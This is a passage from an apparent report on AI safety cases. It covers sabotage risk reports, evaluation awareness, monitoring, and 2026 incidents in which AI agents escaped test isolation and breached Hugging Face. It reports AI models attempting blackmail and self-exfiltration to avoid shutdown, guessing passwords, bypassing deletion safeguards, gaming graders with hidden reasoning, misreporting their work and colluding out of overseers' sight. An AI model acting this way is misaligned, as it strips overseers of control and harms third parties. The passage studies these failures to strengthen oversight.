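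Specialists did worse than generalists. The median virologist predicted 40%, against 16% for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, but the result raises doubts about a safety case that relies on specialists in the threat. In these two studies, forecasters underestimated how well AI models would do on a test and overestimated how much the models would help people in a laboratory, so a developer can't assume that experts err in the same direction on every estimate.

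Estimates of the final harm are even harder to check. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If no such outbreak occurs in 2028, that will be consistent with all of these estimates. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2% and the estimates moved closer together. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the estimates were better calibrated, but the experts were at least responding to new evidence.

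### A randomised trial in biology

The trial measured how much an unprotected AI model improves a novice's chance of success, an input that the example safety case leaves experts to estimate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is a common laboratory tool. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their safety classifiers.

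Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, but this null result is not evidence that the models had no effect. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

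After the trial, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. By this estimate, AI help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

The invented calculation shows what this means for a safety case. If the chance of success without AI is 0.10% and novices make 100 attempts a year, multiplying that chance by each figure gives:

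| Effect of AI help | Expected events per year | Change from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0.074 | −0.026 |
| 1.42 times | 0.142 | +0.042 |
| 2.62 times | 0.262 | +0.162 |

With a limit of 0.10 extra events, the central estimate supports the claim but the upper end contradicts it. Applying the result for a typical laboratory task to a whole attempt is also a large assumption, because the trial supplied the materials and equipment and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore cannot show whether the risk was acceptable.

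Other results from the trial point towards some benefit. People with AI models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In growing human cells, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups, however, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much stronger effect on computer-based work, where AI models enabled people with limited training to match or exceed experts. The gap suggests that written advice is less useful when success depends on manual skill.

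The trial ended in August 2025, and its participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Repeating the trial with newer models would help only if it were larger. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded again, the trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, by the standard formula for a one-sided test. That is about four times as many as took part.

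## Tests of how a model behaves

Safeguards against misuse are designed to stop people from using a model to cause harm. They do little about a model that causes harm on its own initiative, such as a coding agent that plants a flaw in its developer's software. If a model is capable of serious sabotage, the developer can restrict it or argue that it could do harm but will not, which is called a trustworthiness argument.

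Evidence that a model will not misbehave is harder to get than evidence that it is unable to. Training a copy of the model on worked answers can bring out a hidden ability, but training a copy to misbehave would change the tendency that the developer wants to measure, so it would show only that the training worked. Testers therefore mostly put the model in situations where it could do harm and watch what it does.

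### Rare behaviour and recognisable tests

Suppose testers watch a model in 3,200 simulated sessions and never see it sabotage anything. By the 3/n formula from the discussion of red teams, they can claim with 95% confidence that it sabotages fewer than about one session in 1,070. A model that sabotages one session in 10,000 would have about a 73% chance of getting through the test without an incident. In real use, it would sabotage about 100 of every million sessions. More testing would help, but a model with access to important systems might do lasting damage by succeeding once.

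The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model sabotages 10% of tasks when it believes they are real, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of tests. Testers would measure a sabotage rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the true rate, and a larger test would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

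Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave the model work as a research agent inside an AI company, with chances to undermine safety research. In 9.8% of runs, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test. In a second version, which started partway through a transcript where the model was already undermining the research, the figure was 2.8%. AISI attributes these low figures mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic.

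But when AISI asked Opus 5 directly to tell real sessions from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.7 scored 72%. A model that seldom mentions a test may therefore still be able to recognise one. AISI does not know how far models can act on that recognition without writing it down, though there is some evidence that they can. It is therefore not confident that good results in its tests reflect how models behave in real use.

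Other measurements of what models write are hard to reconcile. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models, while data from one auditing tool suggested the opposite. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, the model mentioned being tested less often than the models it was compared with, and Anthropic could not explain why. A fall in such remarks is good news only if the model is also recognising fewer tests.

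### Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a full argument about the risk from a real model's own behaviour, and it knew of no other leading developer that had done so. It focused on Claude Opus 4 and on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low, but not completely negligible (Anthropic, 2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a limit set in advance.

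The report makes three general claims:

- Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- Claim 2: On complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone prompts it to.
- Claim 3: Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare, isolated settings.

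Claims 1 and 2 are inability claims, while Claim 3 is about what the model would choose to do. Much of the evidence for Claim 1 consists of ordinary mistakes. For example, Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, and it tried to receive payments into accounts that did not exist.

Three tests support Claim 2. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, so it was easy to catch. In the second test, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and either the sabotage was obvious or the work was good enough to use. The third tested whether it could sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks. It did very badly when the checks were intermittent, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work looked obviously different. Anthropic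 was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance on any of the three tests.

For Claim 3, Anthropic carried out an alignment audit that included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation between people and Opus 4. Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals, but in extreme simulated situations the model sometimes tried to steal a copy of itself or blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. In other simulations, when told to take initiative, it locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and police about apparent wrongdoing.

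Anthropic considers these results compatible with Claim 3 because the model acted openly and took its goals from the scenario. That is a reasonable interpretation of blackmail in a contrived story. But if Claim 3 is compatible with blackmail, the report needs to state clearly what would count against the claim, and it doesn't.

Anthropic also asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence for each claim. It thought this very unlikely for Claim 1, partly because it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliability, and faking unreliability throughout that training would be difficult. To distort the evidence for Claim 2, the model would have had to realise it was being tested and decide to reason openly about its task, without writing down any reasoning about that decision. For Claim 3, the model would have had to hide its goals in hundreds of simulated settings without once revealing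 them, which Anthropic considered unlikely because of Claim 2.

The defence of Claim 3 therefore depends on Claim 2, which depends in part on Claim 1. A model that became reliable on long tasks would weaken all three, and a developer would find it hard to make Claim 1 again for the leading models of 2026. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, described earlier, was more than 11 hours.

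Anthropic did not think the three claims were enough on their own, so it also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It was least able to rule out that the model might leak company secrets to harm Anthropic, which is also the route furthest from a catastrophe. Its staff could not agree on a probability for the overall risk.

### What METR accepted and disputed

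METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's overall conclusion and with Claim 1, and mostly agrees with the other two claims. It lists three significant problems and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant and seventeen minor problems, and the numbers fell partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

The most important dispute is about what a model can do without written reasoning. Claim 2 covers complex tasks, but METR argues that recognising a test, or leaving a bad motive out of the written reasoning, may not be complex. After enough training, a model might do either without reasoning about it in writing. Claim 2 would then give little support to Claim 3, and the audit's good results could come partly from the model behaving better when it recognised a test.

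METR suggests one way this habit could arise. During training, models sometimes learn "reward hacking", getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic trained against the cases it caught, which could have taught Opus 4 to hide such behaviour better. METR was not convinced by Anthropic's evidence that this hadn't happened, but still thought the model's limited abilities made the worry much less serious.

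Anthropic had supported its audit with two experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a hidden flaw. Anthropic's methods found the flaw in both experiments. METR was not surprised, because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. A method that finds such flaws may still miss one that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

The third significant problem concerned two of the nine routes, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. Anthropic had argued that these would require complex actions, but did not explain how it had determined this. METR pointed out that existing models might be able to carry them out if a company took no precautions.

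The review also uncovered something that tests of the model might never have revealed. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say that work with the reviewers supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

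METR could interview only one employee before it published, and Anthropic had the right to review the text for confidential information, although Anthropic made no changes. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later METR pilot with several companies, in which the companies could not veto the main publication. METR considers this an improvement but cautions that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

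When METR reviewed the first full argument about a model's behaviour, it had doubts about the audit but accepted the low rating, mainly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and partly because of experience with earlier models.

### How the ratings changed in 2026

Anthropic published a second sabotage report in February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was using this model heavily for its own coding and data generation, so the model would have had more opportunities for sabotage. The report argued that the model had no coherent dangerous goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was again that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

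METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. thezvi also thinks the absence of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the rise in risk as models improve.

A reviewer can also accept one part of a company's risk assessment and reject another. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

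The wording of the ratings has changed little:

| Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |

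Without numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much higher the risk has been since Mythos Preview, or how much further it could rise before "very low" became "low". Anthropic itself mixed up the two terms in the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. In June 2026, it corrected the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text (Anthropic, 2026).

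Anthropic bases its rating for Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and no more worrying in its behaviour, so the assessment of Fable 5 still applies. That assessment in turn builds on the one for Mythos Preview. Reusing an earlier assessment saves work and is sound if that assessment was right. But any mistake about Mythos Preview would carry over to the later models, and the comparison would not reveal it.

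Most of the evidence about Opus 5's behaviour comes from an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions. In each, an AI investigator sets up a situation and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and an AI judge scores the transcript on several dozen traits. Opus 5 was Anthropic's best-behaved model so far on this audit, but Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. They can support the claim that Opus 5 behaves better than Opus 4.8, but not a claim that its rate of sabotage is below some limit. The investigators and the judge were Claude models too, so they may share blind spots with Opus 5.

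To make tests harder to recognise, Anthropic let the investigators use real computer systems and copies of its own code. It also built 163 scenarios from real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. Making tests more realistic is probably a better response to evaluation awareness than counting how often the model mentions being tested, but AISI's 95% result suggests that even realistic copies contain clues that they are tests.

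Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model tried to get around a restriction or, more rarely, to gain access to a service illegitimately. An early version that had lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic does not regard this as a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. In SHADE-Arena, under realistic conditions, Opus 5 completed the harmful side task undetected in roughly 4–5% of attempts. This rate was higher than that of earlier Opus models but well below that of Mythos Preview.

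AISI's results make it harder to understand why the ratings were so stable. In the tests that began with sabotage already under way, Opus 5 actively continued it in only 2 of 1,482 runs. Mythos Preview did so in 1.7% of runs and Mythos 5 in 13.6%, eight times as often, yet Anthropic gave both Mythos models the same overall rating. Perhaps other evidence outweighed this result, or Anthropic thought the situation was too artificial to matter. The rating alone doesn't show how bad a result would have to be to change it.

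### Readable reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can sometimes show why the model did something. In one simulated session from the Opus 5 audit, the model received a reminder to get the user's confirmation before deleting any data. In its private reasoning, the model quoted the reminder and treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient confirmation. It then deleted 120 jobs. Without the reasoning, a reviewer might have thought that the model had overlooked the reminder.

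A model's written reasoning works as evidence only if it includes the considerations that affect what the model does. Anthropic found that Opus 4's reasoning generally appeared consistent with its actions but often left out important influences. AISI recorded a mismatch between reasoning and output in 1.6% of Opus 5's runs and 15.6% of Mythos 5's. A low mismatch rate is reassuring, but this measure can't detect a motive the model never writes down.

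Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out but still act on them. This is why METR's question about training pressure mattered, and Anthropic has moved away from such pressure in newer models. A safety case that uses chains of thought as evidence therefore needs both the transcripts and a record of how the developer trained the model.

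### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, so it does not depend on what the model writes. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three safety arguments for more capable models, one of which relied on interpretability. A year later, Anthropic made no significant use of such methods in its audit of Opus 4, though it expected them to give firmer protection against models that deliberately undermine tests.

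For Opus 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at each point in a text into a short English description. An AI investigator then compared these descriptions with the model's written reasoning, mostly in transcripts that other monitors had flagged.

In one transcript, from an expense-checking task, the model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without a note. If the descriptions are accurate, the model was thinking about a test without mentioning it in writing, which METR had argued might happen with Opus 4.

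In another transcript, a rule blocked the model from deleting rows in a database, and it found a way around the rule without asking. The tool's descriptions suggested the model believed the user had already approved the deletion, but the user had not. This looks more like an error than a plan to disobey, and the two would need different remedies.

A trained system generates the descriptions, and they may be wrong. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic selected ones that already looked suspicious, so they can't show how often such hidden reasoning occurs in normal use. The method can provide a defeater for the claim that a model's written reasoning is complete, but a developer could not yet use it to show that a model has no dangerous goals.

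### An argument from theory

In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute proposed another source of support in a sketch of a safety case that uses debate. During training, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and the developer rewards it. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best strategy. If theorists could prove this for ideal debaters, a developer would have a reason to expect honesty even on questions that people can't easily check.

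Even with a proof about ideal debaters, the developer would need experimental evidence that training had brought the real model close to the best strategy, and that the judge's mistakes did not consistently favour one kind of false answer. The developer would also have to show that the model stayed honest in everyday use, when no opponent was there to challenge it. Evaluation awareness is a problem here too, because a model might learn to be honest only in what looks like a debate. Some of the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, so the sketch is more useful as a research plan than as support for releasing a model.

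### A model that OpenAI held back

Behavioural tests can also lead a developer to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the newer model was worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

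A bad result of this kind is easier to interpret than a good one. A model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well than badly, so evaluation awareness would probably make deception look rarer than it is. The tests may still have exaggerated the problem if the scenarios were unrealistic, but OpenAI did not need a precise rate to decide that the new version was worse than the previous one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

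OpenAI has also published guidelines for documenting the safety of training, which it hopes will eventually amount to safety cases. They call for running worst-case stress tests, checking whether models recognize or game their tests, and not training on the chain of thought. Senior leaders would have to approve each training run, and staff would record their objections beforehand. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but does not think that following all of them would produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

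OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further and use it for later models. If OpenAI guides that training with the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, passing them later will be weaker evidence of honesty, because the new model may have learned to pass those tests without becoming more honest in general. OpenAI would need other tests that played no part in the training.

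## Incidents and records from real use

Most of the tests described so far took place in settings that the developer believed it controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had been wrong about this, because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Incidents like these are a different kind of evidence because nobody designs them, so they can reveal hazards that nobody had thought to test for.

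### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, during an evaluation of their skill at cyberattacks. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, a Turkish newspaper article summarising OpenAI's report of 26 August, says the main model involved was one that OpenAI used only for research. The agents left their test environment, reached OpenAI's own systems and the internet, and obtained private data from Hugging Face. METR's own investigation, published the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

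Nothing published shows that OpenAI had a safety case for this evaluation, so what follows is a reconstruction. The top-level claim would have been that the evaluation was safe to run. Since the whole point was to test strong attackers, the case would have needed a control argument, with at least three assumptions about the restrictions:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation: the agents cannot reach outside systems | They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
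| No unsanctioned communication between agents | They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Timely detection: staff notice an escape before it does harm | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible |

All three assumptions failed. If a reviewer had given each a 10% chance of failing and treated them as independent, the chance of all three failing would have been one in a thousand. But they were probably far from independent, because an agent that gets out of its environment can also reach other agents, and poor monitoring would miss both the escape and the contact.

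The third assumption already had a defeater. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, reports that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. A safety case would have required someone to record the warning and answer it, which needed no new measurement of the model, but under the same deadline they might have dismissed it in a single sentence.

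### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that these evaluations were misconfigured and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

This is a second failure of the isolation assumption, with a different cause. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to hold them, whereas Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that a model can't escape from a correctly built environment, which a red team can test, and that staff have built the environment correctly, which somebody has to check before each run.

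DT Next reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes from test environments. After failures at four companies, a developer can hardly assume that isolation works without giving support for it.

These events are harder to turn into a rate. DT Next describes about a dozen incidents at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued the company, counts 80 that showed a "loss of control". The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing happened. Even without a rate, the Hugging Face attack refutes the claim that OpenAI's evaluation was isolated.

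### New monitoring and a second escape

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also introduced a rule for alerts, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

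OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but the engineers built the system after the incident and knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI also replayed internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. Neither replay could include an incident that nobody had noticed the first time.

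Another incident, on 20 September, was a better test. A model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation had failed again. The monitoring system detected the failure this time, but one success can't establish how often it would miss an escape.

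### Guidelines for safety cases in training

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September, as news broke that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model can continue. The technical safeguards have three parts:

- Alignment training: Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. Developers also set thresholds for test recognition that block further progress.
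- Containment: Several layers of security surround the model, and red teams use partly trained versions of it to look for gaps. Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour and is tuned to miss as few cases as possible. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review process. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw,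 might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect at once.

The dissenting report would have formally recorded the two employees' warning and required an answer. It will be more useful if its author is from outside the training team, since a colleague on the same project faces the same deadline. The vetoes are also a real safeguard, although every named reviewer works for the company that wants to finish the model. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well.

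Under the suspension rule, a developer whose evidence goes out of date has to stop work until it has revised its safety case, so the case still constrains the developer after approval. Most of the AI proposals described earlier require only the revision. The British offshore regulator has a similar power to stop work, but OpenAI would have to enforce the rule against itself.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and it was still introducing these practices internally when it published them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. The July incident took place during a capability evaluation. The August alert rule covers evaluations in which models use tools, but it is unclear whether an evaluation outside a training run would need its own safety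 case.

### What OpenAI had put in place by November

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the research systems. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

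According to the post, OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training, because it can't yet be sure that the model is aligned. After training, the model needs wider access to be useful, so safety depends more on its alignment. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI starts with a control argument and comes to depend more on a trustworthiness argument.

Automatic pauses also depend on a control that really stops the model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's new "Control Room" can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds, without each project needing its own shutdown mechanism. There is reason to ask for test results, because David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, has written about an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is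 broken*.

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
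- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends on records from real use, which are only as reliable as the monitoring behind them. If the fourth claim is false, a record with no attempts could mean that there were none or that nobody could see them. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

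OpenAI next proposed, on 30 November, that developers across the industry be required to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced, and that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

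In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published the same day, Westover (2026) argued against a related plan that would let outside auditors halt a company's development if they found its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover thinks that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. The plan would also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, leaving fewer records to learn from. Westover prefers immediate limits on AI development, partly because the Hugging Face incident is already sufficient evidence that development at full speed is unsafe.

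That last argument is a good use of the incident, because a serious failure can show that current precautions are inadequate even when no accepted method exists for showing that they are adequate. The incident alone isn't enough to determine how much to slow down.

### Dynamic safety cases

OpenAI's suspension rule applies an idea older than current AI models. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers keep up to date with evidence from a system in use. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They combine safety performance indicators, a tool from the driverless car industry, with arguments that software can check for consistency. Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to revisit that claim and everything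 that depends on it.

The imaginary chat assistant company could use this method for its claim that the assistant can't give an untrained user useful help. Each month, the company would repeat its test of 200 problems with the latest prompts and tools. Suppose the scores were 62, 71, 88 and 104. The fourth score exceeds the company's threshold of 100, so the software would mark both this claim and the top-level claim as unsupported. The company would then have to restrict the assistant or make a new argument, perhaps based on safeguards. With the original safety case, the company might have kept citing the score of 62 for the whole year.

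Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for cyberattack risk. They stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right, especially for severe risks, because a developer that waits for harm to cross a threshold may act too late. Someone also has to think of the right indicators. Messages between agents would have been easy to count in July, and even one would have contradicted the assumption of no unsanctioned communication.

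### What driverless cars can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a published approach to safety cases and a long record of use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) sets out the approach. The top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the evidence covers the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it. Waymo continues to reassess the case after cars go into service.

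Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), also from Waymo, compared the cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human rates came from police crash reports and mileage data, matched to the same places and types of road and vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury. The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions:

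| Outcome of collisions between vehicles at junctions | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's own staff carried it out, people don't report every crash to the police, and the company updated its software during those miles. But even the lower end of the first interval is a large reduction. The record supports a claim about injuries because crashes are fairly common, people outside the company can count them, and the results can be compared with human drivers'.

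The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock put the American death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower, which matches the 3/n formula. At the American rate, 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths on average, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence.

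### Records and rare catastrophes

No developer could collect a long enough record to show that an AI catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. Buhl and colleagues' sketch limits the yearly chance of one to one in ten million. By the 3/n formula, supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. Running many copies of a model at once doesn't solve the problem, because the copies share flaws and could fail together. The record would also end at the first catastrophe, so the developer couldn't learn from it and carry on as Waymo can after a crash.

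The setting is also harder to define for a general-purpose AI model. Waymo can limit its cars to certain streets. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) points out that engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, not from attackers. A general-purpose model gets requests of almost any kind, including from people trying to make it cause harm, so a good record with last year's users may be weak evidence of its safety with next year's.

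Developers could instead count the smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe. Suppose agents try to leave their test environment in one run in 1,000, and monitors miss one attempt in 100. An attempt would then go unnoticed once in 100,000 runs. A company that makes millions of runs could measure how often agents try to leave fairly well if it counted every attempt it saw. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up.

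The second figure can't come from the same record, because attempts that the monitors miss never appear in it. To estimate it, the company would have to plant its own attempts and count how many the monitors catch, but planted attempts might be easier to spot than real ones. No record yet supplies the chance that an unnoticed escape ends in catastrophe, which is the last number needed. Incident logs can show that a safeguard is failing or that a new model makes more attempts than the last, but the estimate of catastrophic risk would still depend on expert judgement.

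## Accident inquiries and studies of whether safety cases work

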